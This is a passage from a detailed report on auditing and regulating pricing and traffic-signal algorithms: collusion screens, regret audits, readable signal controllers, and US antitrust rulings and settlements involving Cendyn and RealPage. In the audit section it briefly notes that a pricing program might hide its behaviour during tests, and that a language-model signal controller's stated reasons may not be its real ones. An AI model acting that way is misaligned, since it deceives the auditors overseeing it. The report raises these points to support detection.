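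Hiding market data from sellers can also backfire. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) simulates two sellers who have no costs and offer identical products. Good and bad periods are equally likely, and at a price of $p$, buyers want $10-p$ units in good periods and $6-p$ in bad ones. Colluding sellers who know which period they are in can charge 5 in good periods and 3 in bad ones, for joint profits of 25 and 9, or 17 on average. If they don't know, their best price is 4 in both, which earns 24 and 8, or 16 on average. In theory, hiding demand from patient sellers should therefore reduce their profits.

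The Q-learning programs did the opposite. Programs that weighted future profit heavily earned more when they did not know the state of demand, while those that gave it little weight earned more when they did. Wang and Ye tested the effect of giving sellers demand data, not of publishing pricing rules, and other kinds of program may behave differently. Still, their result is evidence against assuming that giving sellers less information always lowers prices for buyers.

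Giving different people different information removes most of this conflict. A regulator can examine a rule and its data in confidence, without giving competitors anything new to respond to. Kroll and colleagues note that the legal system already works with partial information, for instance when courts seal juvenile records or limit the disclosure of classified evidence.

### Proof without publication

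Kroll and colleagues go further and describe how an operator could prove that it followed a rule while keeping the rule secret. Before making any decisions, the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. The string hides the rule, but the operator can't swap in a different rule later without being caught. The operator commits to the data behind each decision in the same way. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the sealed rule and data produce that decision, without revealing either. A related work, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, calls this approach "commit-and-prove".

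A toll operator could use this method to prove that a $13 toll came from a formula it had set before the driver arrived. A supplier of rent software could prove that it applied the same rule to every tenant. Kroll and colleagues say that similar techniques can show that a lending rule ignores race, so a supplier might also be able to show that its rule ignores competitors' leases.

The operator has to build these proofs in from the start, and a program that keeps learning would need a new commitment at every update. A proof also does not show whether the rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. The two matching sellers in the marketplace experiment could each prove that they had followed their rule, and buyers would still pay 10. Kim (2017) similarly argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools cannot guarantee a fair result, because the causes of bias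 often lie in society and not in the code.

Public bodies have to justify their choices as well as follow them. *Accountability and Transparency in Urban AI* (Jameson, 2024) points out that thorough documentation of a city's algorithm may still not reveal who judged it good enough, or why. On Interstate 24, a proof could confirm that a 40 mph limit came from the approved program, but it would not show why the designers weighted safety and speed as they did.

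### What would help someone contest a decision?

A second rent figure would be more useful to a tenant than RealPage's formula. The supplier could run the software again without other landlords' data and show both rents. If the recommendation drops from $1,750 to $1,700, the tenant has something specific to dispute. But a small difference wouldn't prove that the software isn't raising rents. If neighbouring landlords already charge high rents because of it, the building's own records will show strong demand, and the second rent will be high too. So the tenant would also need rents from signed leases in similar buildings that don't use the software, preferably in areas where few landlords do.

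Pedestrians can collect some of their own evidence by timing their waits before and after a city changes a signal, and could then ask the city to set a maximum wait. Drivers who think a signal neglects their street would need the city's figures for average delay on both streets, because they can't see the queues the signal responds to.

A driver contesting a speeding ticket from Interstate 24 would need a record of the limit the sign displayed as the car passed. To argue that the sign should have shown a higher limit, the driver would also need the sensor readings and the version of the software in use at the time.

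Drivers deciding whether to pay a toll need to know how many minutes it will save. To dispute the toll afterwards, they would need the traffic estimates and formula used to set it.

To show that apps are adding traffic to their streets, residents of a town like Leonia need to compare days when the apps sent drivers there with similar days when the apps didn't. Without the app companies' data, the town can do little to rebut a state official who says the traffic comes from somewhere else.

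Jameson describes accountability as a relationship with a forum that has the authority to say no, and people who buy petrol may have no such forum. A regulator could give them useful information, for example by comparing margins in their town with those in similar towns where no station uses pricing software. But each station's owner could truthfully reply that they set their own prices and spoke to no one. Hammond and colleagues note that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and that courts have so far said little about what users should expect AI agents to do.

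## How can an auditor find coordination from the outside?

An auditor can look for coordination in the prices that petrol stations posted, even if the owners are telling the truth when they say that they set their own prices and spoke to no one. With a seller's costs and sales, the auditor can also measure how much profit the seller passes up. With access to the pricing program itself, the auditor can run experiments on it. Traffic signals are supposed to coordinate, so an auditor of traffic signals mainly needs to find out who waits as a result.

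### Screens and sudden changes

A screen is a statistical test that picks out markets with unusual prices for closer investigation. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already screens for algorithmic collusion, according to its post *AI and collusion* (2026). It uses the results alongside other evidence, not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis. The post gives no error rates for its screens.

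Auditors commonly screen for prices that barely move. Members of a cartel often avoid changing prices because the others could mistake a small cut for cheating. To measure this, the auditor divides the typical variation in a price by its average. If a product's price averages $20 and typically varies by $2, the result is 10 percent. A drop to 2 percent while costs keep moving as before would deserve a closer look.

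But steady costs and long contracts also produce steady prices, and pricing programs can coordinate without keeping prices steady. The resetting tools on Amazon make prices rise and fall all the time. In the simulated duopoly, this screen can't distinguish two sellers who always charge the monopoly price of 1.92 from two who always charge the competitive price of 1.47, because neither pair's prices vary.

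Auditors can also look for a sudden change in how a seller sets prices, which may mean it has adopted new software. For each week, the auditor fits one statistical model to the data before it and another to the data after it, then checks how much better the two fit than a single model for the whole period. The week with the biggest improvement is the most likely date of the change. But an auditor who tests 200 weeks and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each should expect ten false alarms for a seller whose pricing never changed.

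Requiring several measures to change at about the same time rules out fewer chance results than one might expect. In a study of German petrol stations, researchers looked for changes in two of four measures within four weeks of each other. If the four changes fell in random weeks over four years, nearly a quarter of stations would meet that requirement by chance. The researchers could check their dates against the suppliers' advertising, but an auditor with no such date should trust the result much less.

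Even an accurate screen mostly flags competitive markets if coordination is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 local markets are coordinated, and a screen catches 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the others. It will flag 80 coordinated markets and 495 competitive ones, so about six in seven flags will be wrong. Screening is still worthwhile because investigating 575 markets is much cheaper than investigating 10,000, but a flag is only a reason to ask for more data.

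### Measuring regret in the duopoly

Regret is the extra profit a seller would have made by following a different pricing rule against the same rival prices. If both sellers in the duopoly charge 1.92, each earns 0.337. Either one could have earned 0.410 by charging 1.66, the best price against a rival at 1.92, so its regret is about 0.07 per round. When both charge the competitive price, regret is zero.

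| Both sellers charge | Profit, each seller | Best price for one seller alone | Profit at that price | Regret per round | Cost at which regret would be zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.223 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.685 | 0.300 | 1.56 | 0.315 | 0.015 | 1.24 |
| 1.92 | 0.337 | 1.66 | 0.410 | 0.07 | 1.53 |

A seller with regret may still be pricing sensibly, because cutting its price could lose money in the long run if its rival retaliated. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed to exclude retaliation, so it measures how much immediate profit the seller is giving up.

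Regret can be small even when buyers pay a lot more. At a price of 1.685, the sellers earn two thirds of the extra profit available from collusion, but their regret is about a fifth of its level at 1.92. An auditor who tolerated regret of up to 0.02 would let them pass.

The last column shows that whether a price looks competitive depends heavily on the seller's cost. In this market, a seller that can't gain by changing its price while its rivals keep theirs has a markup of 0.25/(1 − *q*), where *q* is its share of buyers. At a price of 1.92, the share is 0.367 and the markup is 0.395, so the price would be competitive if the product cost 1.53 to make, but it costs 1. A seller could explain away a price of 1.685 by overstating its cost by only 24 percent.

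This kind of measure works well in simulations, where costs are known. Bichler and colleagues simulated 28 markets in which the sellers were standard learning programs, and calculated how much the sellers in each market could still gain by changing price on their own. The gains were 217, 87 and 47 units of profit in the three markets where prices had stayed above the competitive level, and at most 7.1 in the other 25.

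The figure of 217 came from the two UCB programs, whose high prices probably result from poor exploration. A high figure therefore shows that competition has failed to bring prices down, whether or not the sellers are punishing each other's price cuts.

### An audit of the seller's own records

Outside a simulation, nobody hands the auditor a demand formula. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a way to estimate regret without one, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, improved it. The auditor needs the seller's prices, its sales, and the probability with which its program chose each price. There are four steps:

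1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. If the program picked 1.66 at random in 5 percent of rounds, the auditor counts the sales from those rounds twenty times over, so that they stand in for the rounds with a different price.
2. For each price the seller charged, find the replacement that would have earned the most, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost and keep the lowest regret.
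4. Add a margin for error, which is larger when there is less data, and compare the total with a threshold.

This audit requires sales and price probabilities from the seller's records, so the auditor needs the seller's cooperation or a legal power to demand those records. The auditor doesn't need the rivals' prices or the program's code.

The original version required the program to charge every possible price at least occasionally. The refined version drops that requirement, but the auditor must assume that an untested price would have sold as much as the next lower price the seller tried, or to every buyer if the seller tried no lower price. A seller that always charged 1.47 could therefore fail despite pricing competitively. With a known cost of 1, the auditor would have to assume that 1.43 might have attracted every buyer and earned 0.43, almost twice the seller's actual profit. To pass,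 the seller would have to experiment with lower prices, which some customers would notice.

Hartline and colleagues tested how much it matters if an auditor is unsure of a seller's cost. They let two Q-learning programs compete for a million rounds and repeated this 100 times. The sellers had costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and in most runs they ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. For the seller with a cost of 0.10, the estimated regret was about 0.012. If the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.30, the estimate dropped to about 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible. The program used the correct cost throughout, so the seller would not have had to lie to pass.

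The researchers suggest that auditors investigate costs separately, and that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the cost each client enters. For a petrol station, the wholesale price of fuel considerably narrows the range of plausible costs. It would be harder to agree on a landlord's cost of letting one more flat.

The audit may also need far more data than most sellers produce. The refined paper gives a formula for a number of rounds that is always enough for a reliable result. That number is about 190 billion for the duopoly with 15 prices up to about 2, assuming a threshold of 0.03, 95 percent confidence, and a program that gives each price it uses a probability of at least 1 percent. This is a worst-case figure, and the simulated audit gave useful estimates after a million rounds. Even a million rounds would take more than nine years if prices changed every five minutes.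 Hartline and colleagues accept that the method currently suits online markets with very frequent sales.

Sellers who price badly can also fail a regret test. Hartline and colleagues consider this a minor problem, because good pricing programs are easy to get and a firm that wants profit has no reason to use a bad one. That seems too quick, because regret includes all missed profit, even profit missed by charging too little. The landlords without software who charged only about 0.7 times the most profitable markup from 2016 to 2019 would have had regret, and forcing them to pass the test would have raised their tenants' rents. An auditor should therefore check whether the more profitable price was lower or higher than the one charged before treating regret as a sign of coordination.

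### Two kinds of regret

The result also depends on which alternative pricing rules the auditor considers. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what the seller would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Calibrated regret, which the audit uses, allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged, such as 1.66 in place of 1.92 and 1.47 in place of 1.55.

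Suppose two sellers have no costs. In each round, 100 buyers all choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Over nine rounds, both sellers charge $1 six times, $3 twice and $9 once, always changing together. Each seller earns $300 from the $1 rounds, $300 from the $3 rounds and $450 from the $9 round, or $1,050 in total.

No fixed price would have earned that much. A price just under $1 would have won every buyer in all nine rounds, one just under $3 would have won them in three rounds, and one just under $9 would have won them in one round, each earning almost $900. The sellers therefore have no best-in-hindsight regret, even though competition would have driven the price close to zero. Their calibrated regret is large, because a seller who undercut the other by a cent every round would have earned nearly $2,100, or about $117 more per round than it did.

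*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) proves that in markets like this one, prices stay within two price steps of cost if neither seller has calibrated regret. The same holds in the logit duopoly, because programs that eliminate calibrated regret belong to the class that Nisan and Zerah study. They also show that eliminating best-in-hindsight regret isn't enough, because programs without it can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a version of the duopoly where everyone has to buy from one of the two sellers. When Nisan and Zerah ran two standard programs of this type, both still reached competitive prices, so the weaker condition allows high prices but doesn't cause them.

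Both sellers have to meet the stronger condition of having no calibrated regret. Hartline and colleagues cite an example in which one seller meets it, but a rival still manipulates that seller into charging high prices. The rival would fail the audit, but an auditor who tested only one seller could easily test the manipulated one and miss the rival.

### Experiments on the programs

Regret shows that a seller is passing up profit, but not why. An auditor with working copies of the programs can find out by forcing one to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did. The copies must include everything the programs have learned, because an untrained copy of a Q-learning program would start by choosing prices at random. For an agent built on a language model, the auditor needs the agent's own notes and its record of past prices.

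The auditor then runs the market twice from the same point, with and without the cut, and compares the seller's total discounted profit. If the cut lowers profit because the rival retaliates, the threat of punishment is helping to keep prices high. If the cut raises profit, the seller has probably just failed to find a better price. Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so the auditor has to repeat the test, with both small and large cuts.

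Testing one program alone with made-up market data is easier but much less informative. An auditor could check how Calvano and colleagues' programs respond in all 225 states, but an agent that sees 100 past rounds, with 15 possible prices for each of two sellers, could face about 10²³⁵ different histories, which is too many to check. Hartline and colleagues add that real data may look very different from the auditor's, and that a program might hide its behaviour during a test. Their example is Volkswagen, whose cars used software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

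A bigger problem is that a program's prices can depend on its rival, as the language model agents' prices did, and testing one program alone can't show this.

Alternatively, the auditor can run a joint simulation, connecting the sellers' actual programs to one simulated market. Each program should receive the same information, in the same format and at the same intervals, as in the real market, because Bichler and colleagues found that these choices affect prices.

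Joint simulation has practical limits. If 20 pricing programs are in use, there are 210 possible pairings, counting each program paired with a copy of itself, and 1,540 combinations for markets with three sellers. An auditor can reduce the number by simulating only the combinations that exist in real markets, but that requires knowing which sellers use which programs. The simulated buyers also have to resemble real ones, so the auditor should repeat the test with several estimates of demand.

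The length of the simulation also affects the result. The slower standard learning programs needed a median of 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, so an auditor who stopped after 10,000 would report high prices that later disappear. But if the real market reprices once an hour, 600,000 rounds would take about 68 years. The auditor should therefore report both the prices over a realistic period and the prices the programs eventually settle on.

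### Who waits at a signal

Many modern signal controllers log every event to a tenth of a second, including a green starting, a car passing over a detector and a pedestrian pressing the button. An auditor can use this log to calculate how long pedestrians wait after pressing the button, what share of cars arrive during a green, and how often a green ends with cars still queuing. The log won't include pedestrians who never press the button, or cars stuck beyond the last detector.

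Vehicle-trajectory data from phones and connected cars record a vehicle's position every few seconds. An auditor can calculate the delay by subtracting the time the trip would take on an empty road from the time it actually took. Because these data follow a car through several junctions, they can show whether better timing at one signal only moved the queue to the next. But if only 5 percent of cars supply data, a side street with 100 cars an hour yields about five trips an hour, and the auditor may need weeks of data to measure a small change. Older cars without a data connection may also be more common in poorer neighbourhoods, which would make delays there harder to measure.

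With both sources, an auditor can break down the average delay that cities usually report. In this invented example, a city gives the main road more green time:

| | People per hour | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the main road | 1,000 | 20 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Drivers on the side street | 100 | 60 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 50 seconds | 60 seconds |
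| All drivers | 1,100 | 23.6 seconds | 22.3 seconds |
| Everyone | 1,300 | 27.7 seconds | 28.1 seconds |

The city could truthfully announce that delay per car had fallen by 6 percent, even though the average person now waits longer. Counting bus passengers could change the result again.

To compare neighbourhoods, the auditor can group junctions by location or trips by starting point. Grouping by junction is simpler, but a busy road through a poor neighbourhood may mostly serve commuters from elsewhere. Grouping by starting point shows which drivers are delayed but can reveal where individuals live. Either way, a fair comparison uses streets with similar traffic, because even a well-designed plan will make drivers on a quiet side street wait longer than those on a main road.

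### Readable rules for signals

An auditor can't tell from delay records why a controller chose one green light over another. Researchers have tried to make learned controllers easier to understand, but the published results discussed here all come from simulated traffic.

Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, replace the neural network with a short formula. Their software builds formulas one symbol at a time from eight traffic measures and basic operations such as multiplication. It simulates traffic under each finished formula and concentrates its search on those that produce the shortest trips. One of the formulas it found was

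$$\text{priority} = L \times D^2$$

Here $L$ is the number of cars on the arriving lane divided by the combined capacity of the arriving and departing lanes. $D$ is the number of cars close enough to cross during one green divided by the number of vehicles at the junction. The controller adds up the priorities of the movements that would get a green together, then gives the green to the group with the highest total.

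Suppose 40 vehicles are at a junction, and each pair of lanes can hold 80. Twelve cars are heading north, but only 4 are close to the light. Eight are heading east, all of them close. The northbound priority is (12/80) × (4/40)², or 0.0015, and the eastbound priority is (8/80) × (8/40)², or 0.004. The eastbound cars go first because more of them are close enough to use the green light.

An engineer can check this formula by hand and see who might lose out. When all the cars on a lane are close to the light, the lane's priority grows with the cube of their number, so two cars outrank a single car by 8 to 1, and eight cars outrank it by 512 to 1. A lone driver on a side street could wait a very long time because the formula, like max pressure, leaves out how long anyone has already waited. It also leaves out pedestrians. These omissions would be much harder to find in a neural network.

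SymLight's formulas also produced the shortest average trips on all six road networks, although their lead over some other readable controllers was too small to be statistically significant. On one network from Hangzhou, the average trip took 90 seconds, compared with 121 under max pressure and 103 under a small neural network called TinyLight. In Los Angeles the times were 410, 588 and 490 seconds. A formula learned in Hangzhou also worked in Atlanta, where trips averaged 240 seconds, compared with 328 for MPLight, a neural controller also trained in Hangzhou. Liao and colleagues report no test on a street or with people, so their claim that readable formulas would build trust is still a guess.

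Decision trees, which choose a signal phase using a series of yes-or-no questions about traffic, are another readable option. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) trains trees to imitate neural controllers, giving extra weight to moments when a bad joint choice by neighbouring signals would badly disrupt traffic. In simulations that included a corridor of seven junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, this method matched the best earlier ones with a fraction of the computing time. If the tree runs the signal, an auditor can read the actual reason for a red light from its questions. If a neural network runs the signal and the tree only describes it, the explanation will be wrong whenever the two disagree.

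### Looking ahead and giving reasons

Another approach keeps the neural network and shows a human operator the likely results of its choice. SPOT, the software presented in *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026), draws 100 choices from the controller's probabilities, simulates what follows each distinct choice, and repeats this for three steps, or about 15 seconds of traffic. It compares the controller's most likely path with the main alternative and shows the operator one of three labels, TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE.

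SPOT was demonstrated at one simulated junction, where a stopped vehicle blocked a lane just beyond the sensors' range. The controller's data looked normal while a queue built up out of sight. Ten seconds after the blockage began, SPOT advised the operator to intervene and switch to a different phase. SHAP, a standard method that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision, gave no warning because the inputs hadn't changed.

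The demonstration has a serious weakness. SPOT needs a simulator that predicts the next few seconds, and in this experiment the simulator apparently contained the blocked lane. On a real street, operators would have to set up the simulator from sensor data, so it would also lack the blockage. Gozlan and Goldman also discuss only two decisions in detail and don't report how often SPOT's advice was right. They plan to study whether SPOT helps people make better decisions.

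Language models can state reasons in ordinary English. Yu (2026), in *DGLight*, trained one to read a description of the traffic, write out its reasoning and choose a signal phase. In simulations of Jinan and Hangzhou, it performed best overall among the language model controllers compared and was competitive with strong conventional controllers. The evidence that its reasons are sound is a set of selected examples in which the reasons fit the chosen phase.

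The training method gives little reason to trust those explanations. A separate neural network scored each answer only on the phase chosen, so a false reason didn't lower the score. An auditor could test the explanations by changing the facts they mention. If the model's explanation for choosing east-west is that its queue is the longest, the auditor can shorten that queue in the description and run the model again. If the model still chooses east-west but gives a new reason, queue length probably wasn't why it chose that phase.

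## What does the law require of pricing algorithms?

An audit can show that pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level, but high prices alone are not illegal in the United States or the European Union. The main laws against collusion apply only when companies have agreed or knowingly cooperated. Investigators can examine contracts, data transfers and a supplier when competitors use a common pricing algorithm, but they usually have no similar evidence to examine when two programs separately learn not to undercut each other.

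### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing automatically, but only after someone shows that the companies had a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Two petrol stations have not made such a commitment if their pricing programs respond only to each other's posted prices.

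Conspirators rarely leave a written agreement, so courts accept circumstantial evidence. Under *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a Third Circuit appeals ruling on Atlantic City hotel prices, customers must show that the companies behaved alike and point to "plus factors" such as a motive to conspire, actions that would be irrational in a competitive market, or signs of an actual plan. In a market with few sellers, the first two factors may prove little, because each seller can work out for itself that a price cut would provoke the others to cut theirs. If sellers in the duopoly keep their prices near 1.92 for that reason, economists would call it collusion, but the law would not.

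Courts have a practical reason for stopping there. A judge can order companies to stop sharing data, but can hardly order a seller to ignore how its rival will react. The judge would have to tell the seller what to charge, and courts are poorly equipped to regulate prices.

The FTC can also sue over "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, and it relies on this power in its claim about Amazon's Project Nessie. But courts have limited the power. In 1984 an appeals court threw out an FTC order concerning a petrol additive whose four makers had each adopted practices that softened price competition. The FTC had shown neither an agreement nor any other oppressive conduct. It is unclear whether a program that learned to punish price cuts would count as oppressive.

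European law reaches a little further, because Article 101 of the EU's treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system, whose administrator sent them a message announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that courts could presume that an agency that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting. A company that knows of such a cap can therefore be found to have broken the law if it stays silent and keeps using the software. But the same court has long held that companies may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, which fairly describes a program that learns from posted prices.

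### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used pricing products from the same company, Cendyn. The main one, GuestRev, recommends room prices at least once a day and can load them directly into a hotel's system. According to guests who sued in both cities, Cendyn has advertised that clients accept 90 percent of its recommendations. Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results in these cases within a year.

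When the Ninth Circuit decided *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Las Vegas guests had already dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other to follow the software. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. The judges replied that a licence requires a hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but doesn't restrict how anyone competes to rent out rooms. They compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all charge extra for a late check-out, but each would still want to win guests from the others as much as before. If every contract needed defending once prices rose, a hotel might even have to defend hiring someone to paint its dining room.

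The comparison fits a supplier that gives every hotel the same facts better than it fits one that recommends prices. As in the earlier example of two neighbouring buildings, software that recommends prices can lead managers to compete less without meaning to. But the guests had not alleged that GuestRev worked this way, or that it used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The Ninth Circuit noted that sharing such data might change its analysis. It also did not decide whether a company restrains trade by letting a third party make binding pricing decisions for it.

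The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the panel's ruling creates a new kind of agreement that is not subject to the rule of reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the court was the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss. In this case, the guests did claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They alleged that the software combined private price and occupancy data from competing hotels, and that every hotel knew this. They also alleged that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices, and that one of its executives had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

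| | Las Vegas (Ninth Circuit) | Atlantic City (Third Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through the software |
| Competitors' private data | Guests did not allege that it affected recommendations | Guests alleged that it did |
| Acceptance of recommendations | Hotels may trust the software or find it convenient | A 90 percent rate supports an inference of agreement |
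| Power to override | The licence leaves hotels free to set prices | No defence if the hotels had agreed to follow the software |
| Result | Dismissed | Returned to the lower court |

The Third Circuit gave weight to prices and occupancy moving in opposite directions. The guests alleged that the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 percent between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. Casino-hotels have an extra reason to fill rooms because their guests also gamble. The judges reasoned that a hotel that kept its prices up as rooms emptied was acting against its own interest unless it knew that the others would do the same, and they could "think of no other explanation".

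There are other explanations. As the study of rent-setting software showed, a program that corrects a habit of underpricing also raises prices and lowers occupancy. According to the opinion's footnotes, casinos brought in about 72 percent of the industry's revenue in 2017 but 55 percent in 2019, so each hotel may have had less reason on its own to offer cheap rooms (though higher room prices would also have lowered the casinos' share). One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, and its occupancy mostly rose while its prices showed no clear trend. None of this makes the ruling wrong, because the guests needed only a plausible claim at this stage and will have to prove it later.

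Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) write in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* that the two rulings may conflict, which could bring the issue back to the Supreme Court. The conflict is narrower than the results suggest, since the claims differed. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels*, courts are more likely to infer an agreement if each company knew that its confidential data helped to set its competitors' recommended prices.

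For people who can't see inside the software, it matters more how much they must know about it before they sue. The lower court in the Atlantic City case wanted more detail on how the algorithm exchanged information. The Third Circuit answered that guests could not explain proprietary software before discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Under the lower court's approach, a supplier could defeat a lawsuit by keeping its formula secret.

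Business groups fear that the law could reach too far. The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed a brief supporting the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same formulas. The judges agreed that using the same software is not enough to break the law, but replied that a spreadsheet doesn't collect competitors' confidential information. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC: if "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to gather every seller's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all how to price, an algorithm probably isn't either.

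### What RealPage may still do

RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department also treats confidential data as the main problem. Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved it. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and pays no penalty to the government. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which contains the terms, distinguishes running the software from training it.

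When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it may not use nonpublic data from buildings with other owners, with limited exceptions. For example, if a building lacks two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from a building outside the metropolitan area, but it can't use the same data for competing owners.

RealPage may train its models on other owners' nonpublic data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease still in effect. For example, if a tenant signs a one-year lease on 1 June 2026, RealPage can't train on that rent until June 2027. Even then, it may use the rent only to train a model that predicts whether tenants will renew after receiving an offer. Its models also can't learn geographic patterns below the state level, so they can't learn from private data that tenants in one neighbourhood will pay more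 than tenants in the next.

Other terms make it easier for managers to charge less:

- A manager who turns on auto-accept must set the limits on rent changes personally.
- Limits on daily changes must be the same in both directions. If a program could raise a rent by 5 percent a day but cut it by only 1 percent, undoing one day's increase would take about five days.
- The software can't lower a building's target number of leases, except by rounding.
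- RealPage can't discourage managers from rejecting a recommendation or reward them for accepting one.

A monitor, chosen by the Justice Department and paid by RealPage, will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview staff, inspect the code, and obtain documents that show how the models are trained and how they set prices. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four. The department can also return to court within five years to argue that the terms haven't fully solved the problem.

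These powers would let the monitor and the government see most of what is hidden from tenants, but they would not give tenants the same access. The monitor's reports stay confidential unless a court case or another law requires their release. The monitor checks whether RealPage follows the rules on data and features, but the judgment does not require anyone to test whether rents fall.

Critics think the data rules are inadequate because RealPage may still use public data such as advertised rents. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, calling the deal a "sham settlement" and saying that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. RealPage said that the terms "bless the legality" of product changes it had already made or planned. The department received eight public comments and still supported the settlement after considering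 them, according to the Federal Register's *Response to Public Comments* (2026).

Calder-Wang and Kim's results give the critics some support, because the results pointed to joint pricing even among users of Lease Rent Options, which the Justice Department described as less dependent on competitors' private data. If the study and the department are both right, landlords can price jointly without much of the data that the judgment restricts. The rules on overriding recommendations may then help tenants more than the rules on data, because a landlord who can easily reject a recommendation can also undercut competitors.

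The settlement binds only the federal government and RealPage. Perlman (2026), in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*, reported on 1 October that the same court had refused to dismiss claims by several states. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that LivCor, a landlord owned by Blackstone, agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' nonpublic data. WSOC-TV reported that Greystar had earlier settled with several states for $7 million.

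### Stricter terms for a landlord's software

On 6 July 2026, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, a Dallas company that manages over 240,000 apartments, many of them for owners who compete with each other. It used RealPage's products but also has its own pricing software, RaMI. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes terms stricter than RealPage's in two ways. RaMI can't use other companies' nonpublic data even for training, however old it is. It also can't pool rents or occupancy from buildings with different owners, even if Willow Bridge manages them all.

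The second rule addresses a problem that the RealPage case could have left unsolved. Even if landlords stopped sharing data through a supplier, a management company working for several of them could still combine their data.

Willow Bridge may switch to another supplier's software if it gives the department 30 days' notice and the supplier certifies that the product follows similar rules. Without that certification, Willow Bridge must accept a monitor. The government can inspect RaMI's code, and the company must audit its pricing staff and a random sample of its property managers every year. The terms would last five years, or three if the department decides they are no longer needed.

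The Justice Department's proposed terms may leave a gap in how they define public data. Information doesn't count as nonpublic merely because people must pay a third party for it, so landlords could subscribe to the same detailed data service as their competitors. But sensitive information that competitors obtain from each other still counts as nonpublic unless the general public can readily get it too. Whether the terms allow a particular service will therefore depend largely on what it sells and where it gets its data.

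### State laws

The RealPage judgment leaves states free to set stricter rules. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, bans using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which adds little because older law already banned such conspiracies. But the act also bans anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others into adopting its prices. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private.

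AB 325 also makes it easier to sue under California's competition law, whether or not the case involves an algorithm. A complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible, but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This matters for algorithms because customers can rarely rule out that each company chose the software for its own reasons. Critics worry that companies will settle weak claims to avoid the cost of discovery.

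New York went further for housing. Its law, which took effect in December 2025, bans landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents using recommendations from software that collects and analyses data from two or more landlords. Enforcers don't need to show that the landlords talked or agreed. RealPage sued, arguing that the ban violates its freedom of speech. *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (Monterose, 2026) reported on 28 October that a federal court had temporarily blocked the state's attorney general from enforcing part of the law, and that RealPage was opposing an attempt to reopen the ruling.

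Under a separate New York law, a business that uses a customer's personal data to set an individual price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Retailers sued, arguing that the state was forcing them to speak, but a federal judge dismissed the suit in October 2025. Shoppers can learn from the notice that a neighbour may be paying less, but not that competitors share software. The requirement doesn't apply to a rent based only on data about buildings.

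| Measure | Conduct it restricts | What buyers learn | Who can inspect the software |
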